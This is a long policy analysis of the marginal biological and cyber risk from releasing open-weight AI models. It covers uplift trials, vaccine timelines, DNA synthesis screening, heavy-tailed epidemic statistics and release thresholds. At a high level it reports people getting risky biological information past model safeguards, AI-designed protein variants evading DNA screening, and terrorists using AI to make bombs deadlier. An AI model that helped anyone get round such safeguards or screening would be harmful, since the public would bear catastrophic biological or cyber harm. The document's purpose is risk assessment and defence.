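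Few direct tests of open models in biology exist. OpenAI ran some in August 2025 as part of a worst-case study of its own open model, gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Open models were only a few months behind o3 on this kind of question, though the test may hide real differences between the leading models because they all scored about the same.

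These scores are more than a year old, and they come from a developer that was about to publish one of the models. AISI's 2026 study of open models covered only hacking, and no government institute appears to have published an equivalent for biology. A biology version of that study, testing the same open and closed models on a shared set of tasks, would show whether open models trail closed ones by as little in biology as they do in hacking.

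The marginal risk of an open model without safeguards is also greater when the safeguards on closed models work better. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky biological information from models despite their safeguards. If closed models provide the information that easily, an equally capable open model adds little risk. Closed models may have become harder to misuse since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several companies adding safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

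### How strong is the skeptics' case?

Skeptics argue that very few people want to cause an epidemic, and that most of them can't. They say a trained virologist would need little help from a chatbot, while an untrained person would need a great deal, mostly of a kind that text can't provide, such as steady technique and the judgment to see that an experiment is failing. Information from a chatbot would then mainly help people who fail later for other reasons. On this view the written tests are misleading because they measure the stages that are easiest to test. Anterola and colleagues themselves note that no agreed test exists for preparing or releasing an agent. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, describes the evidence of danger as immature and often speculative, and finds no immediate risk from the models available at the time.

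The trials published since that review mostly support the skeptics, whose case is strong for novices using chatbots from 2025. Hong and colleagues found no gain in finished work, and Gupta and colleagues found the least uplift in biology.

Tacit skill may, however, be a weaker barrier than it looks. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Anterola and colleagues cite work by Brent and McKelvey, who argue that models can already guide people through making a live virus, though that work doesn't demonstrate a complete attack. New tools could also let models do or direct some of the manual work. Researchers have linked AI agents to smart glasses and robots in the laboratory. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry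 brief, adds that agents may lower the expertise people need to use specialized biological software, much of which is already open. In the invented example, such improvements move an attacker from the middle column toward the right-hand one.

Another reply is that there are few attackers today partly because few people have the necessary skills, so the small number isn't a separate reason for comfort if that skill barrier falls. Suppose that one person in a million would try to cause an epidemic if they could. Among 30,000 people with the necessary skills, the expected number of attackers is 0.03. If AI gave those skills to 3 million people, the expected number would be three. The calculation assumes that the newly skilled would be as likely as experts to want to attack, which nobody knows.

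Righetti, who worked on both the laboratory trial and the first forecasting study, made a more careful version of this calculation in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He assumed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a fairly complex pathogen by ten percentage points, and also enabled them to plan an attack. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The result depends on a ten-point gain in real ability, and Hong and colleagues found no sign of such a gain in their participants.

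Skilled teams are a bigger gap in the evidence. The laboratory trial tested novices, and a group with equipment and practice is already past some of the stages where novices fail. Advice on a specific technical problem could matter more to such a group, and Anthropic's figures of nearly two times are almost the only relevant public measurements. The skeptics' point that experts need no help is plausible for the best-trained people, but less so for a team with general laboratory skills and no experience with the particular virus.

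Nobody can recall published weights, so people will be able to combine a model released now with laboratory tools developed later. Evidence that novices gained little from AI models in 2025 is therefore a better reason for keeping an existing hosted model available than for publishing the weights of a stronger one, which people may still be running in 2030.

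## Why do defenses against biological attack lag, and can AI speed them up?

People who respond to outbreaks can use AI models too. They have to notice the outbreak, identify its cause, design a vaccine or treatment, and then test, manufacture and distribute it. Shortening a step that is already quick hardly speeds up the response, so the value of AI to these defenders depends on how much it can shorten the slow ones.

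### Where the time goes

The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019, and health officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of cases on December 31. Scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and US government scientists had designed a vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, and US regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18.

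Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and the vaccine's authorization. If software had produced the design instantly and halved the 63 days between design and first dose, the vaccine would have arrived about a month sooner.

Trials took up most of the remaining 277 days. Moderna's main trial enrolled about 30,000 volunteers and gave half of them a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. If 1% of a placebo group of 15,000 falls ill in two months, the trial has 150 cases to compare with those in the vaccinated group. If the disease is ten times rarer, the trial needs 20 months or ten times as many people to reach the same number of cases. An AI model may help companies pick vaccine candidates that are more likely to work, but it can't speed up volunteers' exposure to the virus.

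The two days of design also depended on years of earlier research into related viruses. Preparation also helped Uganda respond faster to Ebola. In September 2022, the country declared an outbreak of a type of Ebola that had no approved vaccine. The first doses of an experimental vaccine arrived 79 days later, after the last known patient had left the hospital. When the same disease returned in January 2025, doses were already in the country, and a vaccine trial began four days after Uganda declared the new outbreak.

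Regulators also move faster when a new vaccine is a small change to an old one. In June 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration asked companies to update their COVID-19 boosters for new variants. It authorized the new boosters two months later without waiting for another large trial. But by the following May, only about 17% of Americans had received one.

Software can shorten some of the six steps much more than others.

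| Step | A recent duration | What takes the time | What software can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Bird flu in US dairy cattle: about four months before confirmation in March 2024 | Whether anyone tests animals, patients or sewage | Spotting odd patterns in data people already collect |
| Identify | COVID-19: 11 days from the reported cluster to a published genome | Getting samples, sequencing them and sharing the result | The analysis, which is already quick |
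| Design | COVID-19: two days | Earlier research on related viruses | Most of it, especially for unfamiliar viruses |
| Test | COVID-19: 277 days from first volunteer to authorization | Waiting for infections and side effects | The choice of candidates, but little of the waiting |
| Manufacture | COVID-19: overlapped with the trials, because companies made doses before they had results | Factories, materials and quality checks | Some planning and process control |
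| Distribute | COVID-19: more than two years before low-income countries had adequate coverage | Money, supplies, staff and public trust | Some planning |

The last figure comes from IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

Governments have set a 100-day target for a large part of this sequence. According to the *100 Days Mission* from CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, the goal is to be ready to produce safe, effective and affordable tests, treatments and vaccines at scale within 100 days of identifying a virus that could cause a pandemic. A country could meet this target without having vaccinated anyone by day 100, because the target covers only readiness to produce.

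The target is not yet achievable in many areas, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Research funding for tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 fiscal year, and the United States and several European countries made further cuts in 2025. Treatments lost the most funding. The secretariat also names problems that a better AI model would not solve, such as test developers' difficulty getting patient samples and regulatory requirements that differ between countries.

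The secretariat expects AI to help design vaccines, find new uses for existing drugs, and improve surveillance. One example it gives is VaxSeer, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helps choose strains for the yearly flu vaccine. Health officials have to choose months before flu season because factories need that long to make the doses, so better prediction can improve a vaccine even if manufacturing gets no faster. When its developers tested VaxSeer on ten past seasons, its choices for one type of flu scored better than the World Health Organization's in nine of them. Because the test used past seasons, it doesn't show how many illnesses the model would prevent.

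### How a vaccine differs from a patch

Unlike a copy of a software fix, each dose of a vaccine needs someone to give it. At five minutes per dose, a billion doses take about 83 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 42,000 full-time staff. Reaching people who live far from a clinic takes longer.

A software company can also withdraw a bad update and restore the old version, but nobody can take a vaccine back out of a healthy person. Regulators therefore have good reason to demand more evidence before a vaccine is used than a software company needs before shipping a fix. Slow testing is partly a safeguard that defenders would want to keep.

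An infection also keeps spreading while people prepare the response. If cases double every ten days, there are half as many when protection arrives ten days sooner, and an eighth as many when it arrives 30 days sooner. Saving a month on a year-long response could therefore prevent much more than a twelfth of the harm. In real outbreaks, cases do not keep doubling at a steady rate for a year, because people change their behavior and some become immune, but the early days matter most. Faster detection is especially valuable because it lets every later step start sooner.

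### Updating the software that screens DNA orders

The closest biological parallel to a software patch is an update to the software that screens DNA orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genome usually needs synthetic DNA, and many suppliers use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Suppliers can update this software as easily as any other.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) tested whether AI could defeat this screening. The researchers used openly available protein-design software to generate altered versions of hazardous proteins, then checked by computer whether screening tools would flag the corresponding DNA. They generated more than 75,000 variants, and the tools missed thousands of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip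 past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers worked with four DNA companies on testing and fixing the tools, as *The Paraphrase Project* describes.

Of the 75,000 variants, the updated tools caught 97% of those judged most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication. Nobody knows how many of the missed variants would work as real proteins, because the researchers tested predictions and did not make the hazardous proteins. IFP reports that harmless proteins altered in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in laboratory tests. The study therefore demonstrated a gap in screening but did not show that an attacker could have used it.

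In some ways this was a very good patch, because defenders found the flaw before any known attack and sent the fix to a small number of companies instead of billions of people. But fixing a software bug removes it from every updated copy, while screening is closer to antivirus software, which needs new updates as attackers change their methods. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, said the harder problem will be predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has made yet. The update also has no effect at companies that don't screen.

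### How many companies screen

Many large suppliers screen voluntarily. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has had a common screening protocol since 2009. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has estimated that the consortium's members hold about 80% of the world market. The estimate is undated and probably several years old, and it measures sales, so the share of companies that screen could be much smaller. IFP counts about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. IFP's report cites tests, most of them unpublished, in which screening across the industry was not good enough to stop a determined buyer.

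Screening costs money, and a company that skips it may win the order. Gammack, who heads a company that does screen, makes this complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. In June 2026, a group that included the heads of the leading AI companies asked Congress to make screening mandatory (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026).

The White House issued a policy on November 5, 2026 that is a partial fix. NTI explains its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers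 who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies, and a later administration could revise it. Drew Endy of Stanford University is concerned that NIST may lack the money to do its part (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to all buyers.

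Elsewhere, the European Union has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, Britain has named mandatory screening as a priority, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. American rules may have effects abroad before these governments finish legislating. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. IFP cites a German supplier that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

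IFP's report models a buyer who may be deterred, find a supplier that does not screen, or get caught and perhaps try again. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% makes almost no difference, and the benefit rises quickly only above 50% to 60%. The report sets a target of more than 80% by 2030. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote the report, and the model depends on their assumptions about deterrence and policing. Still, it is plausible that modest voluntary gains would achieve little.

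AI can help with the most expensive part of screening, checking that a customer is legitimate. In a study that IFP cites, AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the saving removes much of the financial reason for small companies to skip the check.

Screening may get weaker as technology improves. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that screening orders for whole genes is no longer enough alone, and that many current methods may need further updates because of AI agents. They work at Sentinel Bio, so this admission runs against their interest in promoting screening. They remain optimistic about better tools, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well.

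### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Filters, germicidal light and masks protect people before anyone knows what the pathogen is. Buildings and hospitals can install or stock them in advance, which avoids the wait for design and trials.

These defenses can end an outbreak without stopping every infection. If each infected person infects two others on average, the outbreak shrinks once they prevent more than half of those infections. If cleaner air prevents 30% of infections and masks prevent 30% of the rest, each infected person infects an average of 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 others, and the outbreak slowly fades. A pathogen that spreads to four people on average would require much stronger measures.

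Air filters are a mature technology. Since 2023, US health officials have recommended that occupied rooms get the equivalent of at least five changes of clean air an hour, but the recommendation is not binding and many older buildings fall short. In 2021, Congress gave schools $122 billion that they could spend on ventilation, among many other things.

Germicidal light is at an earlier stage. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that kills airborne microbes and appears much safer for skin and eyes than the light from older germicidal lamps. In 2022, researchers found that far-UVC lamps cut the level of an airborne test bacterium by about 98% within five minutes in a room-sized chamber at the University of Leeds. Few buildings have the lamps, and questions remain about the ozone they produce and the effects of years of exposure.

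Protective equipment is simple, but people need it in very large quantities. When COVID-19 reached the United States, the national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95% of test particles. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year, nearly 300 times as many. Reusable respirators reduce the number needed, but someone still has to buy and store them.

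Wastewater monitoring helps defenders notice an outbreak even if infected people never see a doctor. The US program began in 2020 and has covered more than a thousand sites, mostly testing for particular pathogens. To catch an unknown pathogen, laboratories have to sequence everything in a sample and look for genetic material that does not belong. SecureBio, which developed the virology test, runs a program that does this.

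AI could help recognize unfamiliar sequences, but only in material that a laboratory has sequenced. Suppose one genetic fragment in ten million comes from a new virus when 1% of a city has it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will see about 100 from the virus. If only one person in 10,000 has it, the laboratory will see about one, and it would have to read many times more fragments to be sure of detecting the virus. Earlier detection therefore depends heavily on the budget for sequencing. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting the US wastewater monitoring program from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

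Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom Wang also quotes, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation because they help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. The same argument supports clean air, which would also prevent ordinary flu. These defenses are worth funding whether or not AI makes attacks more likely, and none of them requires access to a model's weights.

### Do biological defenders need open weights?

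The strongest case for open models is in preparing for outbreaks before they happen. Uganda's four-day start in 2025 was possible because researchers had already made a vaccine candidate. Many laboratories could prepare candidates for many virus families, and they would often want to train a model further on their own results. An open model lets them do this without the developer's permission.

Open models designed for biology have a good record here. Scientists around the world use AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, to predict the shapes of proteins. In 2025, researchers reported that proteins designed with RFdiffusion, an openly available model, had protected mice from lethal doses of snake toxins. Wittmann and colleagues also used open software to find the gap in DNA screening. If only a few companies had held such tools, outside researchers might not have found it.

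DNA suppliers and hospitals may also need to run models on their own machines, as Hugging Face did during its breach, to protect customers' commercial secrets and patients' records. Outbreaks often begin in countries where laboratories can't easily pay for commercial access to models. Refusals or a suspended account could also obstruct a virologist, as they can a software defender.

Much of this case applies to specialized models such as RFdiffusion, many of which are already public. The case is weaker for the weights of a new general-purpose language model, which add less to what these laboratories already have. An open language model could still help scientists write code, read the literature or plan experiments, and removing biological data from its training would take away some of that help. Most of the same help is also available through a hosted service.

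Vetted access is also easier to arrange in biology than in software, where volunteer maintainers may struggle to qualify. Most organizations that can turn a design into an approved vaccine already deal with regulators. Wittmann and colleagues set a precedent for vetting by withholding some of their data and letting a biosecurity nonprofit decide who could see it. Developers could meet the need for privacy by giving selected institutions a copy of the weights under contract, though such copies can leak, as LLaMA's did.

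Vetted access for defenders can change the result of Commey's formula. In case (b) of the earlier worked examples, where defense was weak, release added 0.121 a year in extra defense and was better than controlled access only if attackers would otherwise find a substitute within about five weeks. If vetted access gave defenders the same capability from the first day, the extra defense from release would fall to zero, θ would rise from 0.966 to about 1.08, and controlled access would be better however quickly attackers found a substitute. Nobody has measured these inputs for biology. Slow approval, or a program that left out laboratories in poorer countries, would restore part of the advantage of release.

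For now, open weights seem to matter less to biological defenders than to software maintainers. The best evidence against this would be vaccine or disease surveillance projects that depended on an open general-purpose model because vetted access was unavailable or inadequate. A register of public health laboratories' refused or delayed requests for access would help show how common such cases are.

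## How much do rare, very large harms change the comparison?

Expected harm depends on how many attacks succeed and how much damage each success does, which can range from slight to enormous. Harms are heavy-tailed if a few very large events make up most of the total. Epidemic deaths are heavy-tailed, since one epidemic can kill thousands of times as many people as another, whereas no single car crash kills a noticeable share of the year's crash victims.

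The simplest heavy-tailed curve is a power law. If u is the size of the smallest event that counts, the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α.

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, so large and small events contribute about equally to total harm. If α is 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, and small events cause most of the harm. If α is 0.5, events ten times as large are only about three times as rare, and the largest events cause most of the harm.

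### When an average becomes unstable

If α is above 1, the average event has size αu/(α−1). This is 3u when α is 1.5, 11u when α is 1.1 and 21u when α is 1.05, so when α is near 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the average. If α is 1 or below, the average is infinite because larger and larger events keep adding to it.

Real harms have limits. An epidemic, for example, can't kill more people than are alive. A limit makes the average harm finite, but the average depends heavily on what the limit is. The table applies the formula to epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, treating any death toll above the limit as equal to the limit.

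| Exponent α | Chance that an epidemic kills over 10 million | Average deaths, limit of 800 million | Average deaths, limit of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 million | 1.2 million |
| 0.62 | 6% | 8 million | 19 million |
| 0.34 | 21% | 57 million | 260 million |

The limit makes no difference in the first row. In the last two rows, raising it tenfold multiplies the average by 2.4 and 4.6 respectively, even though nobody has ever observed an epidemic near either limit.

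Averages of past events usually understate a heavy-tailed harm because the record is too short to include the worst cases. With an exponent of 0.62, about one epidemic in 100 would kill more than 168 million people, and a sample of 20 epidemics would have an 82% chance of including none that large. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the habit of judging future risks only by past experience as the "Lucretius problem". It adds that analysts fail to anticipate many possible disasters from advanced AI, so a total based only on the scenarios they list omits some harm.

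### How heavy is the tail for epidemics?

The exponents 0.62 and 0.34 come from two studies of the same 72 epidemics, which each killed at least 1,000 people and run from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The average death toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, fitted a power-law tail to the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. They capped the possible deaths at the world's population and got an exponent of about 0.62. Their corrected average for all the epidemics is 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 4.9 million in the raw data.

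Exponential growth helps explain why death tolls vary so much. An outbreak that doubles 20 times from one case reaches about a million cases, and one that doubles 25 times reaches about 34 million. Taleb (2020) similarly argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that growth rates can vary within fairly ordinary bounds while the resulting death tolls vary far more widely.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, disputed the power law. He fitted one starting at about 33,000 deaths and got an exponent of 0.34, but a log-normal curve fitted the data at least as well. In a log-normal curve, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, so the average is finite and the largest events are rarer than in a power law. Corral found that simulated log-normal data looked the same as the real epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's tests. The log-normal curve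 improved on the power law except among the 21 largest epidemics.

The choice of curve matters less here than the argument implies. A log-normal curve is also heavy-tailed, and Corral's fitted values give an average of about 26 million deaths per epidemic. More than half of that average comes from impossible epidemics that would kill more people than were alive in 2020. Applying the population limit reduces the average to about 14 million, which is still twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure.

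The data are a bigger problem than the curve. The list has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, so it must be missing many smaller ones. Short records tend to understate harm, but these omissions have the opposite effect, because they make the average recorded epidemic deadlier than the average real one. Cirillo and Taleb changed the death tolls at random by up to 20% and still got an exponent below 1, but as Corral points out, resampling the epidemics on the list can't correct for those missing from it. The exponent is also uncertain because so few epidemics are large. Cirillo and Taleb's standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values above 1, where the average would be stable.

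Records of natural epidemics cannot show how deadly a deliberate one would be. Many of those epidemics happened before vaccines and antibiotics existed. An attacker might also choose a pathogen worse than those nature usually produces, or make one that barely spreads.

### Is software different?

Cyber losses have a heavy tail, as biological harms do, so rare disasters matter in both domains. Cirillo and Taleb wrote that, as far as they knew, only war deaths and operational risk losses were as erratic as epidemic deaths. Operational risk covers a company's losses from failures of its systems, staff and procedures, including fraud and hacking.

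For data breaches, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated an exponent of about 0.7 in 2010, based on the number of personal records exposed. Benjamin Edwards and colleagues later found that a log-normal curve described breach sizes, so the dispute resembles the one about epidemics. Neither result applies directly to financial losses, because losing a thousand times as many records doesn't cost a company a thousand times as much.

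The best-known extreme case is NotPetya, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another). In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software. Within hours it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion. Microsoft had released a fix for the main flaw three months before the attack, but NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could expose many patched ones.

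NotPetya did so much damage because many organizations failed together for the same reason. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their failures are independent, about 100 companies fail each year and the total loss stays close to $100 million. If they all depend on one program and fail together, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. There is then an 82% chance that 20 years of records would show no loss at all.

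Defensive software can also make many computers fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. Defenders benefit greatly from being able to send a fix to every user at once, but a bad update reaches every user the same way.

AI might make computer worms more common. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, looks at major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. Better security has made such attacks much harder, and states carried out the recent major ones. GovAI expects many other people would use worms if AI lowered the skill required. Its estimates draw partly on a small 2025 survey, which predates the large jump in AI hacking ability in April 2026.

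Everyday crime still seems to account for most known cyber losses. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The NotPetya attack caused damage equal to about 2% of that annual total. The estimate combines security spending with losses extrapolated worldwide from a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024 reporting losses of $16.6 billion, which is a minimum because many victims never report a crime.

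The worst cyberattack might still cost far more than NotPetya. A worm that stopped a tenth of the world economy for two weeks would cost about $420 billion, over 40 times NotPetya's damage, if nobody made up the lost work later. However, companies can often restore their systems from backups, whereas deaths in an epidemic are permanent. Both domains have heavy tails, but the upper limit on harm is probably much lower for software, unless an attack disables hospitals, power or water for long enough to kill large numbers of people.

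### One forecast, 300-fold apart

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people rose by 1.2 percentage points if AI matched a team of virologists. The estimate covers all death tolls above 100,000 and doesn't separate larger epidemics from smaller ones.

| Assumed deaths per epidemic | Added expected deaths per year |
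|---|---|
| 100,000, the minimum | 1,200 |
| 1.4 million, the average implied by Righetti's calculation | about 17,000 |
| 19 million, a power law with an exponent of 0.62 and a limit of 8 billion | about 230,000 |
| 30 million, roughly the toll of COVID-19 | 360,000 |

The answer changes 300-fold even though the probability stays the same. People who agree about how much AI helps an attacker can therefore disagree about whether the danger is closer to that of a rare disease or a major war. The probability is also very uncertain. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasts in the highest quarter were at least 200 times as high as those in the lowest quarter.

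Waiting to see what happens would do little to settle the question. Even if AI added 1.2 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, there would be an 89% chance of ten years without an additional one. A developer that released a dangerous model could easily see no additional epidemic for a decade and wrongly conclude that the release had been safe.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated the harm from open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He thought releasing them would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping all such models closed with good safeguards, though he was very uncertain.

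Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he takes to have killed about 30 million people. He thought open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33 points, or additional deaths from events of other sizes.

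Greenblatt valued each death at $1 million to $10 million to include the wider economic damage, which gives a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open release would match this, since it would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1% to 1%. He still concluded that such releases are probably worthwhile because of their effect on other risks, chiefly because he thinks open models help people prevent an AI takeover.

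Greenblatt's figure applies only to models that pass his capability level. In 2025, he thought some leading closed models might already have passed it. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial has since found no clear gain among novices using models from that year, so models may still be below that level for laboratory work. Greenblatt also expected the number of deaths to keep rising as models improved, and to fall if companies screened DNA orders much more strictly.

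### Would anyone try?

One objection to Greenblatt's estimate is that terrorists rarely try to kill as many people as possible. The security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage with few resources. Entrants proposed many plots that didn't need a biological weapon, and terrorists have not carried out attacks of that kind.

The historical record supports this objection. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have favored cheap, reliable, adaptable tools over sophisticated ones. Firearms, homemade explosives and vehicles account for more than 80% of attacks in the last decade, according to a study by the think tank CSIS, as reported in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). A group that experiments with new weapons also gives intelligence services more chances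 to catch it. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

Greenblatt agrees that the small number of potential attackers greatly reduces the risk. But he finds it hard to be confident that there are too few to make even a handful of slightly competent attempts, and the low probabilities he uses require no more than that. He also worries that one widely reported attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have.

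A rough calculation shows why typical attacks can't settle this disagreement. Suppose there are 10,000 terrorist attacks a year. To reach Greenblatt's 100,000 expected deaths, only one attack in 3 million would have to cause a pandemic the size of COVID-19. Even if every attack in the last decade had used guns, bombs or vehicles, we couldn't tell whether the true rate was one in 3 million or zero. The record can't confirm Greenblatt's figure either, and that figure depends on a judgment about a few people who may not exist.

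The evidence on whether terrorists will adopt AI is better. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and improve its security. None of this has led to a catastrophic attack. AI may have become one of the cheap, reliable tools that terrorists prefer, but using it to improve a bomb is very different from trying to start an epidemic.

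Opinions also differ on how well past attacks predict future harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* notes that terrorists after 2001 produced only crude weapons of mass destruction, which killed few people, but argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably change this. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars between smaller powers affect the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, which it splits into the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity. It expresses more confidence that such wars will raise the success rate than that they will raise the other two factors. It warns that the real effect could be lower than it estimates or significantly higher, especially for biology.

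### Comparing deaths with dollars

Greenblatt's range of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year happens to match the interval for the cost of cybercrime, but this doesn't mean that open models are equally dangerous in the two domains. The cybercrime figure covers all such crime, most of which would happen without any new release, while Greenblatt's covers only the harm that open models add. The widths aren't comparable either, because his range comes entirely from the value he puts on a life and would be much wider if it included his uncertainty about the number of deaths.

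Suppose open release raised cybercrime by a tenth, or $50 billion a year. A rise of 1.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic would have about the same expected cost if the average epidemic killed 400,000 people, valuing each life at $10 million, or 4 million people, valuing each life at $1 million. The real increase in cybercrime depends on how a developer releases a model and what else is available.

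Converting deaths to dollars at $10 million per life applies a value typical of rich countries to everyone, even though governments in poorer countries use much lower figures. Multiplying deaths by a fixed value also treats 30 million deaths in one year as no worse than the same number spread over a century, although a sudden epidemic could overwhelm hospitals and governments. The cyber estimate leaves out deaths, such as those of patients whose hospital loses its computers, and it counts stolen money as a full loss although the thief still has it.

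A certain loss of $100 billion a year and a 0.33% yearly chance of losing $30 trillion have nearly the same expected cost. Most people would consider the second worse, because insurance and public budgets could absorb the first but not the second. Commey's formula uses expected harm, so it would treat them as nearly equal. Cirillo and Taleb would plan for extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dikes for the highest sea levels rather than the average. This approach is sensible for deciding how much protective equipment to stockpile, but it is harder to apply to a release decision. A rule that considered only the worst case would forbid any model that added the slightest chance of a pandemic, whatever its benefits.

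### The first major event

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it happened. In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which Stephen Casper and three colleagues make nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. They count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI, including California's SB 53, use similar thresholds.

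In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper says models may not need to be much more powerful than Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models, to carry out large cyberattacks on infrastructure or companies. Open models stay about six months behind, so he expects one with similar cyber abilities by around Christmas 2026, followed by a period of instability. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research and no major incident has occurred.

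Casper predicts that the AI behind a very large attack will probably be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He sees credible risks emerging within months, or a year or two, if they haven't already. These are one expert's judgments, and he admits it is hard to say how close any particular event is.

The definition is useful for checking predictions, but under it an attack that killed 51 people and one that killed 30 million would both count as major. NotPetya caused about ten times the damage the definition requires, although it was a state operation, not terrorism. If Casper is right that the cyber abilities are nearly here, the first major event could well be a cyberattack. That would not show that open models do more expected harm in software than in biology, because the first event to cross a low threshold is unlikely to be among the largest.

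## Can one release threshold cover both cyber and biological risk?

A release threshold is a stated level of capability or risk above which a developer withholds a model's weights or publishes them only under conditions. People who propose one threshold for software and biology may mean a single limit on expected harm, in dollars or deaths, or a single score on a test of ability. "One threshold" can also refer to a single release decision, because a general-purpose model that finds software flaws and answers virology questions has one set of weights, which the developer either publishes or withholds.

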